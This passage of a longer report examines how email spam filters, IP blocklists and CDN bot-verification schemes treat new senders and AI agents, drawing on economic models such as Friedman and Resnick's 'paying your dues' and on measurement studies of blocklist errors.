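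Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land. These payment network schemes matter most at the checkout, where shops mainly worry about whether a real cardholder has authorised the purchase. An assistant that buys a table may eventually have to pass checks by both the payment network and the shop's CDN.

Web Bot Auth is still a proposal, but companies have already adopted it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, has already standardised the underlying signature method as RFC 9421. Cloudflare is taking part in the IETF's work on applying that method to bots. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* reports that the IETF is also receiving proposals for agent identity and for verifiable delegation, which would let a site trace an agent's authority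 back to the person who granted it. A standard signature would let every CDN recognise the same agents, but each CDN would still decide which of them to trust.

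## Why reputation systems tend to favour established senders

A company that rates senders by their past behaviour has no record to judge a new sender by. It must choose how to treat newcomers, and honest ones get the same treatment as dishonest ones. Before Gmail existed, economists had already asked how harsh that treatment has to be.

### Cheap names and newcomers' dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how people cooperate when they can freely change their names. On the internet, anyone can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

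In the model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both players in a pair cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can see who is using it. Each round, a fixed fraction of the players, α, leave for good and new players replace them.

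Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names. They cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke this rule in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the payoff of 2 and return in the next round as a newcomer with whom others will cooperate. The players could deter cheating by agreeing that a single act of it ends cooperation for everybody, but then an accidental act of cheating would end it too.

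Friedman and Resnick call the convention that does survive "paying your dues". Veterans cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it. Any veteran who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again. How often veterans must collect dues follows from the payoffs. Cheating gains a player 1 on the spot. In a round when veterans are collecting, a newcomer does worse than a veteran by 2 − α on average, and the cheat has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game to suffer it. In a large population where mistakes are rare, cheating stops paying once veterans collect with a probability of at least

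`1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))`

If a tenth of the players leaves each round, veterans must cheat newcomers with a probability of about 0.58 to deter players from cheating and returning under new names. Each player then loses about half a unit over a stay that would earn ten under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable convention does noticeably better as long as names are free and people occasionally make mistakes. In any convention that does nearly as well, nearly all the cheating must be by veterans against newcomers.

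Newcomers may have to accept worse terms until they build a reputation. In online trading of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation has to mail their card first. For a new mail domain, the equivalent may be a period in the spam folder. A receiver has reason to distrust the domain because it cannot tell a new bakery from a spammer who bought a domain this morning, and welcoming both would make it worthwhile for spammers to buy new domains.

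Domains cost money, so perhaps their price could deter abuse in place of the poor treatment that newcomers receive until they earn a reputation. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees and found that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor players. In their example, a unit of money matters a hundred times more to a poor player than to a rich one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 units to stop a rich player from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from the whole game and so stays out. Similarly, a domain price high enough to deter a professional spammer could exclude a village choir that runs its own mail server.

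Real receivers can be harsher to newcomers than Friedman and Resnick's model, in which newcomers become veterans after one round, however badly it went, and all players see the same history. A mail server gains no good history from messages that a receiver refuses, and any reputation it earns at Gmail doesn't count at Outlook.

### A score that a newcomer cannot earn

An invented scoring rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a receiver rates each sender as

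`score = (1 + good) / (10 + total)`

where "total" is the number of contacts it has had with the sender and "good" is the number it judged legitimate. The constants have the same effect as giving every sender ten contacts to start with, nine of them bad. The receiver admits anyone who scores 0.9 or more.

A newcomer starts with a score of 1/10, or 0.1, and needs 80 clean contacts to reach 81/90, or 0.9. But if the receiver refuses everything from senders below 0.9, the newcomer can never make a first clean contact, so its score stays at 0.1.

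Systems in use avoid this deadlock by letting some unproven mail through. Under its early formula, Gmail sent mail from domains with middling scores to a content filter, and many servers that use blocklists accept mail from any address that isn't listed. If the receiver in the example provisionally accepted five contacts a day, an honest newcomer would qualify in 16 days.

A new sender limited to five messages a day can complete an 80-contact probation quickly only if it has five a day to send. A shop with a large customer list would use its full allowance. An equally honest plumber who writes to two Gmail users a week would need 40 weeks to reach 80, and might by then have spent as long on probation at Outlook. The plumber waits longer because the receiver counts contacts rather than days.

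A long record also reduces the effect of mistakes. Under this rule, each bad contact cancels nine good ones for every sender. A newcomer that makes one mistake therefore needs 89 good contacts instead of 80 to reach 0.9. An established sender with 9,900 good contacts out of 10,000 could send 991 bad ones in a row and still score above 0.9.

The receiver could be more generous and start everyone at 0.9, with the formula (9 + good) / (10 + total). One bad contact would then lower a newcomer's score to 0.82, so in principle a spammer could send only one message from each new domain. In practice, a receiver often learns that a message was spam only when people complain, and a new domain could send an enormous batch before the first complaint. A high starting score works if the receiver also limits how much newcomers can send at first, and several of the proposals for AI agents rely on this.

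Under Cloudflare's former traffic minimum for Verified bots, an agent needed traffic across many sites to qualify for a status that helped it get into those sites. Agent Community objected in August 2025 that, if the widely accepted mark of good standing depends on one network's registry, "new or niche agents start on the back foot". The dependence on the registry remains even though the minimum is gone.

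### Who pays for a mistake

The threshold of 0.9 reflects a judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose admitting a bad message does the receiver harm *s* and refusing a good one does it harm *f*. The receiver does best to admit a message when the chance that it is good exceeds s / (s + f), so a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if *s* is nine times *f*. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5, and under the first formula a newcomer would need 8 clean contacts instead of 80. Much of a newcomer's burden therefore depends on how heavily the receiver weighs a wrongful refusal.

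*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The costs include people's wasted time and server capacity more than five times what mail would otherwise need, according to a passage quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012).

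False positives harm recipients as well as senders. Rao and Reiley's list of costs includes important messages that recipients miss because they went to the junk folder. Wood (2012) reported in *The surprising economics of spam* that Rao also named lost legitimate mail as a cost when he spoke to Marketplace. For a recipient, missing a job offer is much worse than deleting an advert.

Still, when a filter wrongly blocks a message, the user misses it, and the mailbox provider suffers only if users notice and blame it. They are far more likely to notice if they were expecting the message. Someone waiting for a password reset or an airline ticket will look in the spam folder, complain and perhaps change provider. Users rarely notice when a message from a stranger never arrives. So *f* is large for senders that users already know and close to zero for those they don't. This is an inference from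 incentives, and it predicts only that providers will make fewer mistakes about well-known senders, not that they will make many about the rest.

Website owners face the same imbalance, most visibly with Google. Cloudflare argues that publishers can't realistically block Googlebot, so they have to let Google use their articles in its AI answers as well.

Shopping agents may get better treatment than unknown mail servers. Galilee and colleagues point out that an agent has a paying human behind it, and they warn site owners, "Block it and you block your customer." A shop that turns away the assistant in the earlier example loses the sale of a folding table. But if the CDN refuses the request, the shop may notice only slightly less business that day. A publisher funded by adverts loses less by blocking agents, since they wouldn't have looked at the adverts.

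### Seeing more traffic

Scale helps providers judge unfamiliar senders. Reiley and Rao wrote in a 2012 working paper, *The Economics of Spam*, that economies of scale in preventing spam had helped to concentrate email among a few providers.

If a new domain sends 10,000 messages to people spread across all mailbox providers, a provider with 30 per cent of the mailboxes receives about 3,000 of them. If one recipient in 500 reports spam, that provider has about six complaints to act on. A small host with one in every 10,000 mailboxes receives about one message and probably no complaints.

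A large provider's data advantage shrinks for well-known senders. If nine-tenths of a sender's mail is legitimate, a receiver's estimate of that share will typically be off by about three percentage points after 100 contacts and by 0.3 points after 10,000. The remaining error rarely affects a decision, so a mid-sized provider can rate a big retailer about as well as Google can. The smaller provider falls behind on new domains, small domains and spam campaigns that last an hour.

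A receiver's size can also help newcomers. In the scoring example, the provider with 30 per cent of mailboxes would see a newcomer's eightieth message after the newcomer had sent about 267 in all, while the small host would see it only after about 800,000. A large receiver can therefore recognise an honest newcomer much sooner, if it accepts the newcomer's first messages. Scale does more to reduce the number of receivers judging senders than to make any one of them unfair, but a newcomer has more to fear from a mistake by a receiver that controls 30 per cent of mailboxes.

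Small receivers can make up some of the difference by pooling what they know, as they did early on with shared blocklists. A CDN does this pooling itself, because it sees the same crawler at thousands of its customers' sites, while any one site might get only a few visits.

### Why open protocols still produce a few large providers

Email has not stayed an open field, even though its protocols are public and anyone may implement them. Nottingham explains why in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, where he argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but cannot prevent it, since the causes are often economic. The essay was published in the same series as the internet's technical standards, but it gives his own view, not the IETF's.

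Nottingham's account of email fits the theory closely. Spam defences have made running a mail server increasingly burdensome over the years, which gives people a reason to delegate the job. If a large provider decides against a small server, he writes, the server's ability to function suffers badly and it has "little recourse". He also lists a feedback loop among the general harms of centralisation, in which a central provider uses its data to improve its service while denying that data to others.

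Standards are also voluntary. Nottingham gives the example of XMPP, a chat protocol designed, like email, to let users of different services talk to each other. Many of the largest services that adopted it didn't allow this, and some deliberately locked their users in. A CDN could likewise check the signatures of everyone's agents but decline to recognise anyone else's list of trustworthy agents.

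Schulzrinne (2021), in *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols*, puts more weight on what users want. Most people and firms have neither the skill nor the interest to run internet services, so they pay an operator, and operators have economies of scale. He thinks any plan that expects most people to run their own servers will probably remain niche and at worst amounts to "blaming the victim". He takes his remedies from the telephone network, where American callers can keep their number when they change company and carriers have to connect to each other. An email address normally ties its owner to the provider, so he suggests making dominant providers forward mail for customers who leave.

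Portable addresses would make it easier for users to leave a provider that filters badly. This would help a refused sender only indirectly, because the users who would have to leave never saw the message.

### The case that CDNs are becoming arbiters

Hogg and Hwang (2025) wrote *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* in July, just after Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. They accept that abusive scraping is a real problem for small sites. But they object that each website used to set its own crawling rules, and now one company with a very large share of the web's sites can shut a crawler out of much of the web at once. Cloudflare maintains the list of AI bots and updates it unilaterally. It also has its own AI products and was planning to handle the payments. Hogg and Hwang ask whether a new crawler that competed with one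 of Cloudflare's partners would "conveniently end up on the block list".

They give no example of that happening, and Cloudflare's process has since become more open. The structural part of the argument holds up better, because Cloudflare still defines the categories and decides which bots count as Verified.

Cloudflare responds that its customers decide. Galilee and colleagues write that site owners choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners, and that Cloudflare uses the same tools as its customers, with no privileged access. They say that "no single company owns the rails" because the tools are based on open standards.

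Any site owner can override Cloudflare's settings, move to another CDN or check signatures on their own server, but Cloudflare decides for owners who never open the settings page. Suppose that among the owners of a hundred new ad-funded sites, ten choose to block agents, ten choose to admit them and eighty do nothing. Ten sites will block agents if Cloudflare admits them by default, and ninety will if it blocks them by default. The owners are equally free to choose in both cases, but Cloudflare's default determines the outcome for the eighty who do nothing.

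The key question is how many site owners simply keep the default, and Hogg and Hwang invoke "the strength of defaults" without measuring it. A careful test would compare sites that joined Cloudflare just before and just after 15 September 2026, when the default for new domains changed, and count how many in each group block agents a few months later. If the two groups looked alike, Cloudflare's reply would be right. If nearly all the later sites blocked agents on pages with ads and few of the earlier ones did, Cloudflare would in effect have made the decision.

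Cloudflare doesn't own the method of identifying agents, which uses open standards, but the method only identifies who is sending a request. Two guidelines for intermediaries from Nottingham are a better test of the arrangement. An intermediary should join a conversation only when at least one of the main parties takes positive steps to include it, and it should see and control no more than its task requires. A CDN meets the first guideline because the site owner hires it. Under the second, a CDN that filters bots needs to refuse requests on the owner's behalf, but it doesn't obviously need to set the policy for owners who haven't expressed a preference.

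Unlike the site owner, an agent's operator is not the CDN's customer and cannot switch to a different gatekeeper for the same site.

### Agents that work for their users

Which agents get through matters partly because of whom they serve. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the first successful AI agents to belong to large platform companies or firms that hope to become platforms. These companies have the users, data and existing investment, and they can buy or obstruct rivals. Their agents could steer users towards the company's own products or advertisers while learning enough about them to make leaving painful.

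Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud. They expect platforms to restrict such agents however they can, so they propose that competition regulators ban platforms from blocking AI agents from their ordinary user interfaces, and perhaps require them to offer properly authorised agents a programming interface too. Their precedent is net neutrality, the principle that network companies shouldn't discriminate between kinds of traffic.

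Advocates of agents loyal to users take several objections seriously. Users may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, as hundreds of millions already do with chatbots. A company that sells loyal agents has the same profit motive as any other and may later abandon that loyalty. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. The advocates' main reply is that agents can get round the network effects that defeated those attempts. For example, a person's agent could combine feeds from several social networks, so the user needn't wait for friends to move to a new one.

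That reply works only if the networks let the agent in, so much of the argument depends on the rule against blocking. The rule would also fit poorly with the sites that CDNs protect, because Kapoor and colleagues aim it at dominant platforms, whereas many of the sites refusing agents are small publishers. One benefit they claim for agent advocates is that users could get a platform's content without its targeted advertising. An ad-funded publisher would see that as a reason to refuse them, and Cloudflare's default for pages with ads serves such publishers.

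Their plan also needs gatekeepers. "You cannot govern what you cannot identify," they write, and they want agents to carry credentials certifying that they meet minimum standards. Someone has to issue these credentials. They also propose clearinghouses to protect transactions between agents. They think these would not become the new platforms, because platforms get their power by bundling many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. Email gives a reason to doubt this, since a blocklist operator also has only one function and can still cut a sender off from much of the world.

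### Designs meant to give newcomers a chance

Engineers at Cloudflare, Mozilla and the IETF know about these problems, and some of their proposals would weaken the newcomer's disadvantage.

In its October 2025 proposal for lists of signing keys, Cloudflare suggested that sites could start with a lenient policy. A site would admit every signed agent by default, and would slow one down or contact its operator only if it made too many requests. Newcomers would have to prove almost nothing to gain access. Anyone could then curate their own list, as volunteers already do for IP addresses and AI crawlers.

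Cloudflare's own products block unverified bots unless the site owner chooses otherwise. The registry format doesn't require anyone to be lenient, and it can't make site owners compare curators. Most owners will probably use the list that comes with their CDN.

Mozilla's *PACT* explains how PACT tokens would carry a user's good standing from one site to another. A business that knows the user, such as a newspaper they subscribe to, acts as an "Anchor" and gives their browser a few anonymous Endorsements. When the user or their agent visits a shop, the browser exchanges one Endorsement for a Credential, which contains a hidden counter. The shop can raise or lower the counter as the visitor behaves well or badly, but it never learns the count or which Anchor vouched for them. An agent's operator could also act as an Anchor for its own agents, if sites were willing to trust it.

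The secrecy also puts new Anchors at a disadvantage. A site cannot tell which Anchor vouched for an abusive visitor, so it has trouble judging a new Anchor. Mozilla admits that sites may then stick with conservative choices and that this could create "a new form of gatekeeper". It suggests pooling encrypted reports so that sites can see how each Anchor's users behave overall, but this still needs to be worked out. Because sites cannot tell one Anchor's visitors from another's, they must also start every visitor with the access that the weakest Anchor they trust deserves, which gives them another reason to drop weak Anchors.

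The blog rud.is (2026), whose author does internet-wide measurement, predicts a "ratchet". At first, a token only saves the visitor a puzzle. As more visitors carry tokens, those without them look more suspicious, and each site sensibly becomes a little stricter with them. Eventually people can barely use the web without a token, although nobody decided to require one. Archives, security researchers, feed readers and users of the anonymity network Tor would be among those harmed. The blog recommends many independent issuers, a way to appeal against refusal, and a promise never to penalise visitors without tokens.

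Mozilla's safeguard lets someone with no Endorsements earn a Credential by solving a puzzle or opening an account, as people do today. But Mozilla also says in the same article that AI now solves such puzzles faster and more reliably than people do, so sites have good reason to stop accepting puzzles.

Theory gives the ratchet some support. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme, in which an intermediary gives each person one anonymous name per community, for life. The intermediary signs the name without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature, which Privacy Pass, the protocol family behind PACT, also uses. The scheme restores full cooperation because everyone cheats players without a certified name, so in equilibrium nobody plays without one. The earlier scheme therefore relied on the exclusion that rud.is fears as a side effect.

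Cloudflare concedes in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring them, and gives the example of sites that admit only people with an Apple or Google account. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If not, the company says, "we should stop," but it doesn't say who would apply the test.

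**Anonymous rate limits.** A site might not need to know a visitor's reputation if it could limit how much any one visitor can do. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) covers two methods. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a visitor receives one credential for, say, 1,000 visits and derives a new proof from it for each visit. Sites can check that the proofs are valid but cannot link them to one another. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a balance that the site reduces according to how much the visitor uses, and a site that detects an attack can refuse to renew the credential. This works like the probation in the scoring example, capping the harm a stranger can do without requiring a history.

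Someone must still control who gets credentials, or a spammer could collect a thousand of them. In Cloudflare's scheme, the AI platform logs its users in and vouches that each gets only one allowance, which puts its own reputation at risk. An unknown platform would have to persuade an issuer to trust it. Both methods also need the issuer and the site to hold the same secret key, so credentials issued by Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions whose credentials anyone could check are possible but need more computation.

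Cloudflare argues that the web can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The open web has had the first two. Web Bot Auth removes anonymity for operators that sign their requests, and Rescorla and Barnes warn in the IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) that identifying every bot could harm the open web. They would have a bot prove only that it belongs to an acceptable group, but someone would still have to decide who belongs to that group.

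Websites once had to pay a certificate authority to vouch for their encryption keys. Since 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued certificates automatically and for free, so a hobbyist's site can have the same browser padlock as a bank's. This approach looks like a model for helping small agent operators.

Let's Encrypt could make certificates free because they confirm only that the applicant controls a domain name, which a machine can check in seconds. They don't show whether the owner is honest, and rud.is remarks in passing that Let's Encrypt destroyed the use of certificates as a sign of trust. Agent operators can already do the equivalent by publishing a key and signing their requests at no charge. The precedent shows how to make identities cheap, but Friedman and Resnick's result is that cheap identities make receivers wary of newcomers.

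The certificate system is a better precedent for how to hold gatekeepers to account. A handful of companies make the main browsers and decide which certificate authorities to trust. But browser makers also meet with the authorities in the CA/Browser Forum, which Nottingham cites as an example of governing a choke point that the technology can't do without. Authorities have to follow common policies and record the certificates they issue in public logs, and they face consequences if they don't. Cloudflare observed in April 2026 that nothing equivalent exists for the client side of the web, where AI agents operate.

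## What traffic logs show about blocking errors

Given the incentives described above, we can expect receivers to make more mistakes about strangers than about senders they know, but we can't infer how many. Mail servers and CDNs log what they refuse, and researchers have used those logs, along with public blocklists, to estimate how often a refusal is a mistake.

### How much spam the filters stop

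Industry estimates in 2006 put spam at four messages in five. At that rate, someone who gets 20 wanted messages a day is also sent about 80 spam messages. A filter that missed one in ten of those would still let eight into the inbox each day. Filters have to do much better than that for email to be usable.

Most catch rates come from the companies that do the filtering. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier studies that put the accuracy of Gmail's spam decisions above 99 per cent. Seven of the paper's eight researchers worked at Google, and they say they accepted the verdicts of Google's filters because they had no way to check them.

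*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) has figures from outside the large providers. It studies residential proxies, services that route a customer's traffic through ordinary people's home connections. The researchers ran some of the relaying machines themselves and recorded the spam that passed through. Receiving servers rejected 76 per cent of the messages that the spammers managed to transmit. Going by the error messages, blocklists caused about 30 per cent of the rejections, content filters 69 per cent and failed authentication only 0.3 per cent. The servers accepted the other 24 per cent of messages, though some presumably went to spam folders, which the relaying machines couldn't see.

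Postmastery, a firm that works on getting its clients' mail delivered, reports in its *Delivery Benchmark Q4 2024* (2025) that Google accepted 99.39 per cent of legitimate messages, Outlook 99.78 per cent and Yahoo 99.82 per cent. Mimecast, which filters mail for businesses, accepted 95.44 per cent. But an accepted message can still go to the spam folder, and senders who work with a deliverability firm probably look after their records better than most. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* cites a 2024 survey by the mail company Mailgun in which 48 per cent of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam. This is compatible with the high acceptance rates, because the survey reflects what senders believe happens after the server accepts a message.

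Raw volumes are even harder to interpret. The same article reports that, by the data company Validity's count, the number of emails flagged as spam nearly doubled between the first and last quarters of 2024. Either more spam or stricter filters that caught more legitimate mail could explain the increase.

### Two ways to count a mistake

Suppose 1,000 senders write to a receiver for the first time, and 900 of them are abusive. The filter does this:

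| | Abusive senders | Legitimate senders | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 882 | 10 | 892 |
| Admitted | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The filter wrongly blocks ten senders, a tenth of all legitimate newcomers, so its false positive rate (the share of legitimate senders blocked) is 10 per cent. Those ten are only about 1.1 per cent of its 892 blocks, so an engineer who reviewed 100 blocks at random would expect to find one mistake and might be pleased with the filter.

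The share of blocks that are wrong depends heavily on what proportion of senders are abusive. If only 100 of the 1,000 senders were abusive, the same filter would block 98 of them along with 90 legitimate ones. Nearly half its blocks would be wrong, even though its false positive rate would still be 10%. A low share of wrong blocks may therefore mean only that most senders are abusive.

Counting messages instead of senders also makes the problem look smaller. If each abusive sender in the table sends 1,000 messages and each legitimate newcomer sends ten, the filter blocks 882,000 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, so about one blocked message in 8,800 is a mistake. If established senders also send 99,000 messages and the filter delivers them all, it delivers 99.9 per cent of legitimate mail while blocking a tenth of legitimate newcomers.

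A filter's accuracy rate doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes. If 800 of 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that is "99 per cent accurate" makes ten mistakes. All ten could be spam that got through, which would leave users with a little junk, or all ten could be legitimate messages that the filter blocked, which would be one in twenty of the messages users wanted.

An honest newcomer needs to know the false positive rate among newcomers. To measure it, a study must count newcomers separately and establish which ones were legitimate without relying on the filter's verdict. Most of the studies below do only one of these or neither.

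### One address, several people

Shared addresses are common on home connections, as they are among mail servers and in data centres. Internet providers often use network address translation (NAT) to put several customers behind one public address, and they also reassign addresses between customers. A blocklist entry therefore affects whoever shares the address or gets it next.

*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who met blocks and puzzles on every website behind Cloudflare. The person shared an IP address with somebody whose spam campaign had put it on many blocklists, and Cloudflare used blocklists in its ratings. Advice on Cloudflare's community forum was to get a new address, which is impossible or too expensive for many people.

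To see how common such cases might be, the researchers collected 151 public blocklists, containing 2.2 million addresses, over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. Providers don't disclose which addresses are shared, so the researchers wrote a program that explored BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose members reply to messages checking whether they are online. If two members with different identities replied from one address at the same time, at least two people were using it. To find addresses that pass from one user to another, the researchers used the logs of RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices in people's homes and offices. Where a device got a new address about once a day, they treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as changing too.

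About 60 per cent of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and 53 per cent contained at least one changing address. In these percentages, a list with one such address counts the same as a list with thousands. The researchers identified 29,700 shared addresses and 22,700 changing ones, only about 1.3 and 1.0 per cent of all the addresses on the lists.

The study also found that a listing could affect as many as 78 people for as long as 44 days. But the program detected only two users at 68.5 per cent of the shared addresses, and fewer than ten at 97.8 per cent. The average listing lasted ten days for a shared address and three for a changing one. Some listings may have lasted longer than 44 days, which was the full length of the second collection period.

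All of these counts are probably too low, because the program could only see people who used BitTorrent and the Atlas devices are mostly in Europe and North America. The counts also measure only possible harm, since they include people whose address was on a list whether or not any server or website turned them away. In a survey of 65 network operators by the same researchers, 85 per cent used blocklists and 59 per cent used them to block traffic directly. Of the 34 operators who answered questions about changing addresses, 76 per cent thought these made the lists inaccurate.

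The study is more relevant to people browsing the web, or running an agent on their own computer, than to people hosting their own mail. A mail server normally has its own fixed address, and its owner more often worries about what the previous tenant of a rented server did. Devices in homes and offices provide little evidence about that.

Google's engineers had better data, because they could see both abusive and legitimate traffic from the same address. Thomas and colleagues studied 45 million addresses used to abuse at least one of six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and the reCAPTCHA puzzle service, during two weeks in April 2015. Of these, 62 per cent had also carried legitimate traffic. Google could not have solved the problem by concentrating on the most active abusive addresses. The top 1 per cent produced between 48 and 82 per cent of the abuse, depending on the service,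 but they were even less likely than the rest to carry only abusive traffic.

Two-thirds of the addresses were abusive on only one of the 14 days, so a week-long listing would mostly have punished people for abuse that had already stopped. By contrast, about half of the worst spam-sending servers sent spam every day, which suggests that address records work better for mail than for most other kinds of abuse.

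The engineers then simulated what would happen if one Google service blocked every address that another had caught sending abusive traffic. On average, a service would have stopped 14 per cent of its abusive traffic. These shared blocklists would also have blocked between 6 and 16 per cent of legitimate new accounts, but at most 5 per cent of legitimate activity on YouTube, such as likes and subscriptions. They would still have blocked legitimate new accounts when the engineers kept only addresses whose traffic was at least 90 per cent abusive.

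This is the closest these studies come to a false positive rate for newcomers. Somebody opening an account is new to the service, while somebody liking a video already has an account, so the difference fits the prediction that errors fall on newcomers. However, the two activities differ in other ways, and the lists were not designed for either. The engineers call their figures upper bounds because some of the "legitimate" accounts may have been fakes that Google missed. But they also left out any address that the receiving service had itself flagged, including any innocent people who shared it, which pushes the estimate down. Google didn't actually block these people, so the figures describe a policy that the engineers advised against. They suggested that each service's own filter use shared records as one signal among several.

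The same logs are relevant to self-hosters whose whole address range is blocklisted because of one bad customer. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the 256-address blocks with any abuse contained just one abusive address per service. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend rating single addresses, since a rule against a whole block would usually affect all the neighbours of one abusive address.

### A test that found no false positives

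Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, found a much more favourable result. They monitored an Italian service provider, a northern European university and two servers at a Dutch hosting company for three weeks in early 2023, and checked the visitors against six free blocklists. They mainly studied scanners, machines that probe a network for weaknesses.

Even the best list contained only about half of the scanners that visited the service provider and 15 per cent of those that visited the university. Combining it with two others added less than one percentage point. The lists covered 42 per cent of attackers on the Dutch mail server.

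Deri and Fusco also looked for false positives by checking whether any visiting address whose traffic had raised no alarms, or only minor ones, was on a blocklist. None was, even though the service provider alone saw about 1.3 million addresses a day that raised no alarms at all. The researchers conclude that the lists' compilers would rather miss attackers than list innocent addresses.

That is good evidence that the lists seldom include an address for no reason. But the test could not detect the harm that Ramanathan and colleagues were looking for. If one scanner shares an address with thirty law-abiding neighbours and its traffic raises a serious alarm, the address drops out of the clean group, along with all thirty neighbours. The researchers would then count a blocklist entry for that address as a success.

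The lists also covered scanning and malware, and at least one deliberately excluded email attacks. Deri and Fusco did not establish how many of the listed addresses had done nothing wrong on the networks they watched. A list that reliably identifies scanners may be worse at judging whether a small newsletter is spam, a question on which even people disagree.

### How far one listing reaches

A wrong entry on a list does little harm if nobody uses the list. Network owners rarely reveal which lists they use, so Li, Akiwate and colleagues, in *Clairvoyance*, developed a way to infer this from outside the network.

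Every packet of data on the internet's older addressing system carries an identification number. Some older machines take these numbers from a single counter that goes up by one with each packet they send, to any recipient. The researchers probed such a machine and noted the number on its reply, say 100. They then sent it a packet with a forged return address taken from a blocklist, followed by a second probe. If the forged packet got through, the machine used 101 to answer the listed address and 102 to answer the second probe. If a firewall dropped the forged packet, the reply to the second probe was numbered 101. The researchers could therefore detect the blocking without seeing the blocked traffic.

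A December 2019 study tested about 220,000 American machines against nine popular blocklists. A machine counted as using a list only if it blocked every address sampled from that list in three separate runs. By this strict standard, 1.9 per cent of the machines used at least one of the nine. Another 21.2 per cent blocked some of the listed addresses, perhaps because of private lists or rules of their own. Of the 4,253 machines that used a list, 4,142 used the same one, Spamhaus's list of networks from which to drop all traffic. Two universities confirmed that the method had identified their lists correctly.

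The 1.9 per cent figure understates blocklist use in general. The method works only on quiet machines with old operating systems, whose owners are unlikely to be the most careful about security. It also detects only firewalls that drop traffic. A mail server that accepts the connection, looks up the sender and then refuses the message would have appeared to block nothing.

For mail, refusal messages are better evidence because they often name the blocklist responsible. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched 190 million refusal messages collected over 15 months by Coremail, a Chinese email provider serving more than 20,000 organisations. They found 307,244 recipient domains that used blocklists, over 90 per cent of which relied on Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used blocklists, and all 53 used Spamhaus. The true numbers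 are higher, because some servers refuse mail without naming a list. These figures measure how widely receivers use blocklists, but not how many refusals were mistakes.

Receivers that use the same blocklist also share its mistakes. Suppose ten receivers each block a tenth of legitimate newcomers. If they judge independently, the average newcomer reaches nine of them, and all ten are extremely unlikely to block the same one. If they all use one list, a tenth of newcomers are blocked everywhere and the rest reach all ten. Each receiver's false positive rate is the same in both cases. An honest sender blocked by one receiver can ask a contact elsewhere to pass on a message, but not if every receiver has blocked it.

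Large senders get listed too. The same team checked the outgoing mail servers of roughly the thousand most popular domains and found that up to 77 per cent had been on a blocklist at some time. Some of those listings were probably deserved, since criminals do send spam through hijacked accounts at reputable companies. But about half of the domains had 20 or more servers, and a company with that many can keep sending from the others while it resolves one listing. A self-hoster usually has one server, so the same error blocks all of its mail at every receiver that consults the list.

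A few lists, such as UCEPROTECT's, go further and name entire address blocks or autonomous systems, which can each cover thousands of unrelated customers. The bounce messages suggest that UCEPROTECT's reach is limited, at 3,304 domains, or about 1 per cent of the recorded blocklist use. Small operators have good reason to resent such lists, but a UCEPROTECT listing is probably not why most receivers would block their mail.

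### Refusals unrelated to reputation

Receivers refuse some senders that nobody has rated badly. In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, Hager and Petrlic (2026) examine mail that meets every authentication rule and is still returned. If the DNS lookup for the sender's records fails, the receiver can't tell an honest sender from an impostor and may answer with a temporary error. Hager and Petrlic report that these errors seem arbitrary and can account for a substantial share of failed deliveries. Because Google and other providers now require authentication, a DNS fault that once went unnoticed can stop a message.

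Error messages also don't always identify the cause. In April 2025, the mail-filtering company Mailprotector told customers that Microsoft was rejecting messages from some of its addresses (*Intermittent bounced emails inbound to M365 domains*, 2025). The bounce messages linked to a page for removing an address from Microsoft's blocklist, but anyone who followed the link learned that the address wasn't on the list. Mailprotector used these addresses only to pass on mail it had already filtered for Microsoft's own business customers. After more than a week and two support requests, it still had no explanation.

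Both kinds of failure show up in bounce counts but not on blocklists, and someone counting bounces might well attribute them to a bad reputation. A single incident at a company with an open support case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a receiver's own explanation can be wrong.

### Shared addresses on Cloudflare's network

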